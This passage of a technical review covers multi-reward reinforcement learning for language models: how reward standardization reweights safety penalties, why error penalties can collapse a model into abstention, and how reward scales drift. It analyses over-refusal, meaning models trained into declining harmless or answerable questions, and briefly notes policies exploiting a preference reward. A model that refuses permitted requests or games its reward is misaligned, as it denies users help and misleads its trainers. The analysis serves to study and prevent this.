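The remedy was to grant the length reward only to correct answers. Without this condition, a wrong short answer and a correct long one both score 1. With it, the wrong answer scores 0, the correct long answer 1 and a correct short answer 2. For the 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were overlong. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward then steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

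This condition also helps when every response in a group fails the harder goal. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) standardized separate rewards for accuracy and speed. They point out that if all the answers are wrong, speed alone determines the update, and the model learns to produce wrong answers faster. They therefore discarded prompts for which no response was correct. Granting the speed reward only to correct answers would also have removed the speed signal from those groups.

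For safety, the higher-priority goal has to be the condition for earning the other reward, even when it is the easier goal. If only safe responses can earn the helpfulness reward, as in SafeSearch, an unsafe answer gets 0, a safe refusal 1 and a safe, helpful answer 2. On harmful prompts, safety is often easier to achieve than helpfulness, since a refusal is enough. If the easier goal were rewarded only once the harder one was met, a safe refusal would get 0 and a helpful but unsafe answer would get 1.

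### A trivial violation counts as much as a grave one

Standardizing a reward removes its units, and with them the size of a violation. Suppose G − 1 responses have the same safety score and one scores lower by d. The group mean is d/G below the common score, so the odd response lies d(G − 1)/G below the mean. The standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing one by the other cancels d, and the odd response gets

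−√(G − 1).

This is −2.65 for a group of 8 and −3.87 for a group of 16, using the population standard deviation. GDPO uses the sample standard deviation, which gives −2.47 for a group of 8, but d still cancels. Standardization similarly cancels the size of a penalty for wrong answers when developers train models to abstain.

In an invented example, four responses are helpful (score 1) and four are unhelpful (score 0). All eight have a safety score of 1 except one helpful response, whose safety score is 1 − d. The table compares that response's advantage with that of a safe but unhelpful response.

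| Drop in safety score | Total standardized: flawed response | Total standardized: safe, unhelpful response | Each reward standardized: flawed response | Each reward standardized: safe, unhelpful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.97 | −1.00 | −1.65 | −0.62 |
| 0.90 | −0.60 | −0.81 | −1.65 | −0.62 |

Each method misranks one pair of answers. Standardizing the total reward ranks a gravely unsafe answer above a harmless but unhelpful one. Standardizing each reward separately ranks a good answer with a negligible flaw below an unhelpful one, which could teach a model to refuse.

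The second method therefore suits yes-or-no penalties for serious violations. A rare penalty carries little weight in a raw sum, but standardizing each reward separately puts the penalty on the same scale as the other rewards in any group where a violation appears.

Continuous scores are less suitable because they almost never tie, even when every response is safe. If a safety model gives eight safe responses scores between 0.97 and 0.99, standardization enlarges these differences until they count as much as the differences in helpfulness. Some of the safety differences will be noise, and others may reflect habits such as adding a disclaimer, which the policy would then learn.

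Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant could suppress this noise. A constant of 0.05 would reduce the standardized spread from 1 to 0.17 for scores with a spread of 0.01, but only to 0.86 for scores with a spread of 0.3. The developer would have to choose the constant to suit the reward model's scale, which separate standardization was supposed to make unnecessary. The fixed values that Ichihara and colleagues tried also preserve the size of a violation, but they too depend on the developer having measured the right scale.

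Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, don't standardize the penalty. They train image generators on several rewards, each standardized over the whole batch, and use detectors for known ways of exploiting the preference reward. When a detector finds an exploit, any positive preference score is cancelled, but a negative one is left unchanged. Avoiding the exploit earns no extra reward, so the policy can't collect reward by satisfying the detectors.

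### Two opposite corrections

To measure how much influence each reward retains over a whole batch under GDPO, Zheng and colleagues sum the squares of its advantages. Every group in which the reward varies contributes exactly G − 1, however large the differences, and every other group contributes zero. A reward's total influence therefore depends on its nominal weight and on the share of groups in which it varies.

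For a yes-or-no reward that responses satisfy with probability p, this share is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, it is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.99. In the mathematics runs, the length reward's sum of squares was 31–46% of the correctness reward's at step 40 and below 4% late in training. The contribution of harder goals can also shrink. In the tool-calling runs of Zhai and colleagues, the share of groups in which correctness varied fell from 61% in the first ten steps to about 10%.

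To compensate, Zheng and colleagues multiply each reward's advantages by √(π_max/π), where π is the share of groups in which the reward varies and π_max is the largest such share among the rewards. They cap this factor at 5. The 7-billion-parameter model then kept 99% of its training answers within the length limit from step 50, compared with step 142 under GDPO. At step 50, only 1.1% of its test answers were too long, compared with 6.8% under GDPO, but its accuracy was 1.5 points lower. A version that enlarges only positive advantages avoided this loss of accuracy, but 3.7% of its answers were too long.

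Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, make the opposite correction. They argue that a nearly saturated reward keeps too much influence as long as its scores still vary within groups. They therefore multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average score as a fraction of the possible range and γ sets the strength of the discount. In mathematics, correctness improved over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5%, but each configuration was trained only once. The method does not guarantee that the discounted goal stays satisfied.

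Suppose a yes-or-no safety reward averages 0.98 and a helpfulness reward averages 0.60 and varies in every group. With groups of eight, the correction by Zheng and colleagues gives safety 2.6 times the weight of helpfulness, while the discount with γ = 1 gives safety one twentieth the weight of helpfulness. The two corrections differ by a factor of about 50. Which is better depends on what the remaining variation represents. If the 2% of responses that fail the safety check are real violations, they deserve more weight, whereas small differences between continuous scores may deserve less. Neither team tested a safety reward.

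### Few tests with safety rewards

Researchers have tested separate standardization mainly on correctness, format, length and readability. The most direct comparison for safety is in *GD²PO*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). They trained two models using separate reward models for usefulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores averaged over three sets of prompts.

| Model | Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
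|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | GRPO | 5.17 | 6.34 |
| Llama3.2-3B | GDPO | 5.22 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 4.87 | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GDPO | 5.06 | 6.14 |

GDPO improved both usefulness and harmlessness scores for Qwen, but for Llama it slightly raised usefulness and slightly lowered harmlessness. These results are weak evidence about safety because the same reward models provided the training signal and the test scores, the training prompts came from a general instruction dataset, and the main results include no refusal rates.

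The team's own method, GD²PO, also drops responses whose standardized rewards conflict. In its stricter version, a response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on the other has no effect on the update. GD²PO's average scores were slightly higher than GDPO's for both models. However, helpful but harmful answers to risky prompts have this kind of conflict, so the rule could remove the penalty from the answers where it matters most.

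Two other projects use GDPO for safety-related training. *REFLECTOR* (2026) applies it to rewards for safety and for the quality of a model's reflection, as a defense against jailbreaks. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trains a model to judge the safety of AI agents, with yes-or-no rewards for identifying the failure (weighted 0.3), the real-world harm (0.4) and the source of the risk (0.3). A safety judge doesn't choose between answering and refusing, so *AgentDoG 1.5* provides no evidence about over-refusal.

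*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses over-refusal by using the lowest of a response's safety, utility and honesty scores as its reward on harmless prompts. A needless refusal that scores 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0 would then receive 0.1, rather than the average of 0.7. As with a product of scores, the result depends on the scale of each score. If utility scores rarely fell below 0.6, the same refusal would be penalized much less.

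## Collapse into abstention when errors are penalized

A language model that loses points for wrong answers can avoid the penalty by declining every question. Researchers have run into this problem while training models to admit when they don't know something. Their experiments concern facts, but a safety reward can take the same form, with a gain for a good answer, a loss of λ for a bad one, and zero for declining.

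### Why developers penalize errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident falsehoods partly to how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses outranks an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses, for example by subtracting points for errors.

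Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and abstaining earns 0. A model that would be right with probability q expects to earn

m = q − λ(1 − q)

by answering. This is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Answering therefore pays above 50% confidence for λ = 1, above 82% for λ = 4.5, and above 90% for λ = 9.

Several groups have since used this rule as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) showed that such training can miss the threshold entirely. Under certain conditions, the policy stops answering even questions it almost always gets right.

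### How answering dies out

The collapse requires that answering every question loses points on average. In a made-up example with λ = 4.5, 80% of the questions are hard and the model gets them right 25% of the time. The other 20% are easy and it gets them right 95% of the time. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. Averaged over all questions, answering everything loses 2.355 points per question, while answering only the easy ones gains 0.145.

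Such losses are common. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses this scoring with λ = 1. Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

The collapse also requires questions to share parameters. If each question had its own log-odds of being answered, training would raise them for easy questions and lower them for hard ones, and Che and colleagues prove that such a policy doesn't collapse. In a real model, part of the log-odds is shared across all questions. Training on hard questions lowers this shared part more than training on easy ones raises it, so the model answers fewer easy questions too.

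The policy could compensate by learning to tell the two kinds apart, but it learns less as it answers less. Abstaining earns zero whether or not the answer would have been right, so only sampled answers carry information. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to v shows this:

P(1 − P) · m.

A KL penalty should pull the policy back toward its starting point, v_0. The gradient of this pull is

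−P(1 − P) · β(v − v_0).

Both contain the factor P(1 − P), which approaches zero as the policy stops answering. The table continues the example with β = 0.01, a starting model that answers 88% of the time and, for simplicity, the same P for every question.

| Chance of answering | Average push from the reward | Pull of the KL penalty | Push from an easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.59 | +0.005 | +0.18 |
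| 1% | −0.023 | +0.0007 | +0.007 |
| 0.01% | −0.0002 | +0.00001 | +0.00007 |

The KL pull grows with the distance from the starting point, but on the log-odds scale this distance only rises from 2 to 11 between the first row and the last. Over the same rows, the reward's push on easy questions becomes 2,500 times weaker, so training does almost nothing to make the policy start answering them again.

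The KL penalty does little to discourage total abstention either. In the example, the penalty is β · ln(1/0.12), about 0.02 points, while the policy gains 2.07 points by no longer answering. Che and colleagues calculate that for realistic starting models, the starting policy scores better than total abstention only when β exceeds a threshold between 0.04 and 0.14. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy, would make the penalty for total abstention infinite, but standard training doesn't do this.

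The best policy under a KL penalty would still answer the easy questions, but training can stall long before reaching it. The policy eventually escapes the stall because it slowly gets better at separating easy questions from hard ones. If the internal signal it uses to separate them has a limited range, however, escaping can take far longer than any normal training run.

The collapse is hard to see in the reward curve. In the example, the average reward starts at −2.07 and rises to zero as the model stops answering. The best possible value is 0.145, so a policy that never answers achieves 93% of the possible improvement. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so the curve rises steeply and then slowly flattens, as it would in a successful run. To notice the collapse, a developer has to track how often the model answers questions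 it is known to get right.

### Every penalty acts like a penalty of one

Group normalization adds another problem, because when a group contains only two different rewards, it cancels the size of the gap between them. A group of wrong answers and abstentions produces the same advantages whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, and so does a group of right and wrong answers. The value of λ therefore matters only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

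Such groups nearly disappear when answers are rare, because most groups then contain no answer and almost all the others contain exactly one. In a group of size G, a lone answer gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. The average push is therefore proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, as if λ were 1, and it is positive whenever q is above 0.5.

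With λ = 4.5, answering a question at 70% confidence loses 0.65 points on average, yet training now encourages it. Once answers are common enough that groups contain several, λ matters again and training discourages answering. For questions between 50% and 82% confidence, the answer rate can therefore settle near 1/G, set by the group size G rather than the penalty.

Discarding uninformative groups doesn't help. When the policy answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight consist entirely of abstentions, and algorithms such as DAPO replace them with new groups. Che and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves the reward's expected effect per generated response unchanged. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves λ but doesn't prevent the collapse.

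To test these predictions, the team trained a four-parameter decision rule on a fixed signal from a Qwen model. When answers were rare, changing λ did not change the size of the update. The answer rate at which λ began to affect the update fell by a factor of 3.79 when G rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted 4. The team didn't use group normalization when it trained whole models, so the evidence for an effective penalty of one comes from algebra and this small-scale test.

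### The collapse in Qwen2.5

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with λ = 4.5. As in the example above, 80% were hard questions, which the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. Each response had to start with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. They could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

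They measured this probability on 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, which used different random seeds, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time throughout training. They sampled 256 forced answers per question, enough to show with 95% confidence that at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82% threshold at every main checkpoint.

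In a control run for each seed, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on those questions and used the same random numbers. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. Since nothing else differed, the hard questions' rewards must have caused the collapse on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly zero and the KL gradient's norm was below 10⁻⁹, while the control's reward gradient had a norm of 108.

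In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse partly reversed. This model was more cautious from the start, answering only about half of its answerable questions when it could abstain. Its median probability of answering still collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the final mean was only 0.65, so many of the easy questions remained unanswered. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0.

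This late recovery agrees with the theory, but one run can't show how long a collapse usually lasts. A developer waiting for a recovery would also have to keep training for thousands of steps with no sign of improvement.

All the models belong to one family, and Che and colleagues built the data to meet the conditions for collapse. The choice between two tokens is also artificial, since a chatbot can decline in many ways and at any point in a response. They didn't test these free-form refusals. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the result. The team rechecked 3,600 grades by hand and found that the automatic grader's errors were mostly right answers marked wrong. Correcting for this didn't change any conclusion.

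### Train a confidence report and abstain later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and also report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the system shows an answer only if c is above λ/(1 + λ). Since λ plays no part in training, a developer can change it later without retraining.

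The squared term is the *Brier score*, which rewards accurate confidence reports. If the model is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.30. The gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c), which doesn't contain the factor P(1 − P) and gets small only when the reported confidence is close to the model's actual accuracy.

The correctness term α · Y stops the model from improving its confidence score by giving worse answers. Without this term, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero. Che and colleagues show that α must be greater than 1 to rule this out completely, and they used 2. The earlier paper *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also adds a Brier score to a correctness reward, and proves that the best policy for this reward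 is both accurate and well calibrated.

The table shows the results on the same mix of questions. Coverage is the share of answers whose confidence passes the 82% threshold.

| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Accuracy after | Brier score after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, three runs | 47% | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters, one run | 42% | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

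In these runs, the repair avoided the collapse, although the smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have shown. The confidence came from a simple linear readout of the model's internal state. The repair has not been tested with models that state their confidence in words.

Other evidence supports separating the two decisions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict which of its answers were right. On TriviaQA, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the model's own confidence, adjusted to match measured accuracy, showed 20.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong.

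The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a second set of questions that it hadn't been trained on. It still beat the filter, but its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than never answering. A threshold at deployment is only as good as the confidence estimate, which may not transfer to new kinds of questions.

### Three-way rewards that did not collapse

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known success with this kind of reward, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and λ = 1. The model could consult retrieved documents. On the CRAG question set, its share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. After training, it abstained on the remaining 24%.

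Che and colleagues see no contradiction. An effective penalty of 1 changes nothing if λ is already 1, and retrieved documents may make answers accurate enough that answering every question doesn't lose points. The second explanation fits the main result, because the untrained model gave more right answers than wrong ones.

It doesn't fit all of TruthRL's results. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above (1 + a)/2, so each value of a corresponds to a value of λ. Because GRPO standardizes rewards, training with a given a is exactly equivalent to training with the corresponding λ.

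| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

At λ = 3, answering every question would have lost points, since even a model trained only for accuracy was right 60.3% of the time. Yet the policy abstained on only a third of the questions. For a Qwen model without retrieved documents, training at λ = 1 reduced wrong answers from 48.1% to 8.7% and right answers from 30.6% to 24.9%. The model abstained far more often after training, mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

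Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, with penalties equivalent to λ between 1.5 and 9. After 252 updates, the models answered 28–46% of the TriviaQA questions, down from 79% before training, and were wrong less often when they did answer. Average losses therefore don't always lead to collapse into abstention. These models may have been better at telling easy questions from hard ones, or the training may have changed them more gently.

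A third success is weaker evidence of stability. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also started from λ = 1 and then raised the advantage of abstaining on questions the model usually got wrong. Their method abstained more appropriately than the plain three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. They trained each model once, for 20 steps on 656 questions.

Other groups did see a collapse at λ = 1 or close to it. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Llama model as Wei and colleagues, without retrieved documents, on questions it mostly got wrong. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Larger batches avoided total abstention, but accuracy still dropped early in training. The model declined to answer in ordinary text, so a collapse doesn't require a special refusal token.

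Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups dominate early in training, and abstaining always has a positive advantage in them. They still allow abstention but reward it only when every answer in the group is wrong. They also begin with a stage in which only right answers earn a reward on half of the questions. The final model answered 42.7% of the questions correctly and abstained on 40.6%, compared with 34.9% and 53.6% under the plain three-way reward.

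The same reward can affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on medical multiple-choice questions, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for abstaining rose from −0.5 to 0.3. At 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained only 41% of the time. On open-ended questions the reward had little effect, because the models rarely abstained at first and training had few abstentions to reinforce.

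### From factual abstention to safety refusals

None of these experiments involved harmful requests, but parts of the analysis apply to any policy that chooses between answering and refusing. If a good answer gets a reward of 1, an unsafe one −9 and a refusal 0, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the response has more than a 90% chance of being safe. If most training prompts are harmful, the average reward for answering is negative, and the policy may start refusing harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts raises that average, which may be one reason adding them reduced over-refusal in several of the safety experiments described earlier.

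The KL penalty is weak in this case too, because its weakness depends only on how rarely the policy answers. Group normalization also removes λ, as it did before.

Safety rewards often differ from the three-way reward, making a complete stall less likely. A refusal can be the right response to a harmful request, and many reward models score a helpful refusal above a curt one, so a group of eight refusals still produces a gradient. Partial answers also let the policy return to answering gradually. The guard-only reward for Qwen3-4B also led to near-total refusal, but refusals received the maximum score there, so average losses from answering can't fully explain the collapse.

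The repair is harder to transfer to safety training. A model that has to answer every question during training would learn to write harmful answers to harmful requests, and only a filter would keep them from users. Anyone who downloaded the model could remove that filter. Factual answers can be checked against a reference, but here the confidence report would have to predict a safety classifier's output, including its mistakes. The approach may work better for borderline requests, where an unsafe draft does less damage and a separate score can decide whether to show it.

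## Reward scores that shift during training

A developer can measure the spread of each reward's scores and choose weights that balance them, but that balance may change within a few hundred training steps. The policy may start writing responses that the reward models score differently, or meet one goal long before the other. The developer may also replace the reward models partway through, or normalize the scores with statistics that no longer fit them. Each of these shifts the effective weight of safety while the nominal weight stays the same.

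### Responses unlike the training data

Reward models learn from responses by particular language models, and reinforcement learning gradually moves the policy away from that kind of text. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied what this does to the scores. A reward model first converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state* h. It then multiplies h by a list of weights w to get the score. Geometrically, this is

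score = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths (*norms*) of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them.

In the models that Hong and colleagues trained, ‖w‖ stayed near its starting value of 1. Bradley–Terry training favors ever larger gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, so the gaps had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the two responses' hidden states grew throughout training and varied more from pair to pair, with a long tail of very large values.

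Suppose two responses have cosines of 0.05 and −0.05. If their hidden states have a norm of 40, they score 2 and −2. If the norm rises to 60, they score 3 and −3. When the norm rises this much in the safety model but not in the helpfulness model, the effective weight of safety rises by half. In the earlier example of a borderline prompt, compliance would fall from 67% to 55%.

Hong and colleagues tested how reward models handle unfamiliar text by training them on 51,200 prompts with responses from 17 language models. The test sets combined old or new prompts with responses from the same models or from four others. The range of norms differed between these sets, and accuracy fell. They measured accuracy by how well each reward model's ranking matched that of a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment. On new prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward model had a rank correlation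 of 0.705 for responses from familiar models and 0.587 for responses from new ones.

Their remedy adds the square of each training batch's average score, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the reward model's loss. This pulls the sum of the batch's scores toward zero. With this term, the norms varied less and kept a similar range on all four test sets. The rank correlations rose to 0.720 and 0.611, but unfamiliar responses still caused almost as large a drop.

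It is less clear why the term works. Differentiating the formula gives a push proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response, whereas Hong and colleagues argue that the push on each response is proportional to that response's own score. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 has no penalty. The term's average over random batches of B pairs equals the squared overall mean plus 1/B times the variance of the pairs' average scores. It therefore discourages offsets that differ between prompts, but it doesn't directly limit the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and that gap matters more for the effective weight.

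*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) adds a loss term that does limit these gaps, because the distribution of scores was highly volatile while its reward model trained. The term is based on a bell curve centered on zero. Such a term penalizes the square of each score, which discourages scores far from zero in either direction, such as 10 and −10.

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models with different coefficients. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

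| Coefficient | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Safety pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 95.9% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 95.1% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 95.4% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 96.0% | 70.0% |

The term raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones, so overall accuracy did not change. This may still be an improvement, because the benchmark's makers found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how good the trained policy will be.

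The added term improved the trained policies. Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against two smaller reward models, one with the added term and one without, and scored the results with the stand-in for human judgment. The scores kept rising with the added term, but with the ordinary reward model they stopped rising in the second half of training, even though the training reward kept growing. In a later run with the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the added term raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 only from 8.41% to 9.02%, but it shortened the average response by 39%.

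They also tested one way to try to fix a reward model's zero point, which was to add terms to the ordinary loss that push every preferred response above zero and every rejected one below it. With these terms, all four small reward models were less accurate on all four test sets than with the ordinary loss alone. The cost model in Safe RLHF uses similar terms, but the result may not carry over to it, because its signs come from separate safety labels and both responses in a pair can be safe.

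All of these runs used a single reward, and Hong and colleagues measured norms on fixed test sets, not the spread of scores as a policy changed. Their work shows that a reward model's scale can shift on unfamiliar text. The formula for the effective weight implies that such a shift would alter a safety trade-off, but these runs did not test that.

### One goal is met before the other

The Kim and Kumar experiment in which one reward saturated and another took over is more direct evidence because it combined two rewards. On harmful prompts, their 1.5-billion-parameter model earned a reward between 0 and 1 for a safe answer. A second reward, for a property of the reasoning before the answer, could not exceed 0.3. Based on these ranges, answer safety should have dominated.

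It did not dominate for long. The property behind the second reward grew well past the level that Kim and Kumar wanted, and helpfulness fell even on harmless prompts, which had their own helpfulness reward. Kim and Kumar explain that helpfulness fell there because harmful and harmless prompts share one limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

A reward capped at 0.3 can come to dominate the total when the other reward varies less. Suppose, for illustration, that answer safety starts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the capped reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their correlations with the total are then 0.97 and 0.24. Once the standard deviation of answer safety falls to 0.02, the correlations become 0.20 and 0.98. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, the advantage from a gap of 0.1 in the capped reward also grows,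 from 0.24 to 0.98.

Kim and Kumar first tried to restore the balance by updating the model only on responses that had not yet reached the maximum safety score. This overcorrected. Because the second property was closely tied to unsafe answers in the starting model, it now declined during training even though the model still earned a reward for it. Helpfulness on harmless prompts also fell in these runs.

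They then applied each reward only to the part of the response it measured and standardized the two rewards separately. They also skipped responses whose answer had an advantage of zero. Answer safety stayed high, and the second property increased without growing uncontrollably.

The final comparison combined resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless requests into one score between 0 and 1. The model trained with separate rewards scored 0.930. A model trained on the summed rewards scored 0.910 despite the instability, which was still higher than the 0.892 for a model trained on answer safety alone. Each score comes from a single model, made by averaging the parameters of four runs, so chance could account for some of these small differences.

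Few developers can copy this solution for helpfulness and safety, because both rewards usually apply to the whole answer. Developers can still standardize the two rewards separately, but both advantages then act on the same words.

### Retrained reward models

A reward model trained on old responses may judge new ones badly, so some developers retrain it as the policy changes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during it, adding new human choices each time. On one summarization task, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained with only the initial data. Retraining made no clear difference on two simpler tasks, which involved continuing a text in a given style.

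Each retraining of the reward model started from a new random final layer, so the scale and offset of its scores could change every time. Ziegler and colleagues therefore standardized each new reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on responses from the starting model, which is a fixed reference because it stays the same throughout training.

OpenAI's later InstructGPT project corrected only the offset of the reward model's scores and left their scale unchanged. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the team shifted the scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged zero.

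If a retrained safety model gives every response 1.5 times its old score plus 2, the InstructGPT correction removes the added 2 but leaves safety with 1.5 times its former effective weight. Standardizing the scores on a fixed set of responses, as Ziegler and colleagues did, removes both the added 2 and the change in scale.

Without correction, the constant also disturbs PPO. The network that predicts the expected score has learned the old offset, so every response appears better than expected. This adds noise to the updates until the network adapts.

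In practice, a retrained reward model does more than rescale the old scores, because it is meant to distinguish responses that the old model scored alike. The spread of its scores on the current policy's responses might rise from 0.3 to 0.6 while the spread on the starting model's responses stays at 1. The effective weight of safety then doubles despite the standardization. The developer may want this, since the new model has more information, but a check on the starting model's responses would not reveal it.

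Retraining also complicates evaluation. Because each round of Safe RLHF had its own cost model, a lower average cost in a later round could mean either a safer policy or a cost model that gives lower scores. To judge all the policies by the same standard, Dai and colleagues trained another reward model and another cost model on equal amounts of data from every round.

On held-out comparisons, the common reward model chose the more helpful response 74.0% of the time, compared with 75.7–78.1% for the single-round models. The corresponding figures for harm were 70.4% and 74.2–76.1%. The common models had a broader task because they were tested on data from all three rounds. Dai and colleagues could not have used the common models from the start of training, since the later data came from policies produced in earlier rounds.

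### Clipped and rescaled rewards in Atari games

Researchers had to deal with changing reward scales before they trained chatbots this way. In 2015, DeepMind's program DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games with one set of training settings. A reward in Pong is never larger than 1, but a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, so DQN clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

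Clipping made eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man worth no more than eating a small pellet, so the program learned to maximize how often it scored instead of how much. A low cap on a safety score can likewise make the penalty for a severe violation no larger than the penalty for a mild one.

To remove the clipping, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, developed a method called PopArt. DQN's network predicts how many points an action will eventually bring, and training moves each prediction toward a target Y. PopArt keeps running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ:

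μ_new = (1 − η)μ + ηY

ν_new = (1 − η)ν + ηY²

σ_new² = ν_new − μ_new²

Here ν is the running average of the squared targets, and the step size η sets how quickly old targets lose influence. The network then trains on (Y_t − μ_new)/σ_new, where Y_t is the latest target.

In the game's own units, the network's prediction is σ(w · h + b) + μ, where h is its last hidden layer and w and b are the weights and constant of its output layer. Updating μ and σ alone would change all of its predictions, including the correct ones. PopArt therefore adjusts the output layer at the same time:

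w_new = (σ/σ_new) · w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose w · h is 1.5, b is 0.5, μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the network predicts 2. Several large targets then raise μ to 10 and σ to 5. The adjustment changes w · h to 0.3 and b to −1.9, so the prediction is still 5 × (−1.6) + 10 = 2. Without the adjustment, the prediction would jump to 5 × 2 + 10 = 20.

The update also limits the absolute value of a standardized target to at most √((1 − η)/η), which is about 100 for η = 0.0001. If η is 1/G, the limit is √(G − 1). Group normalization gives an advantage of the same size to a single response in a group of G whose reward differs from the others, when the others all have the same reward.

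Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the adjustment on a small network that learned to convert binary numbers into ordinary numbers. The numbers were below 1,024, except for every thousandth example, which was 65,535. Standardizing the targets made learning faster, but without the adjustment, each large number disrupted the predictions for small numbers. PopArt avoided this and could also use a much larger η.

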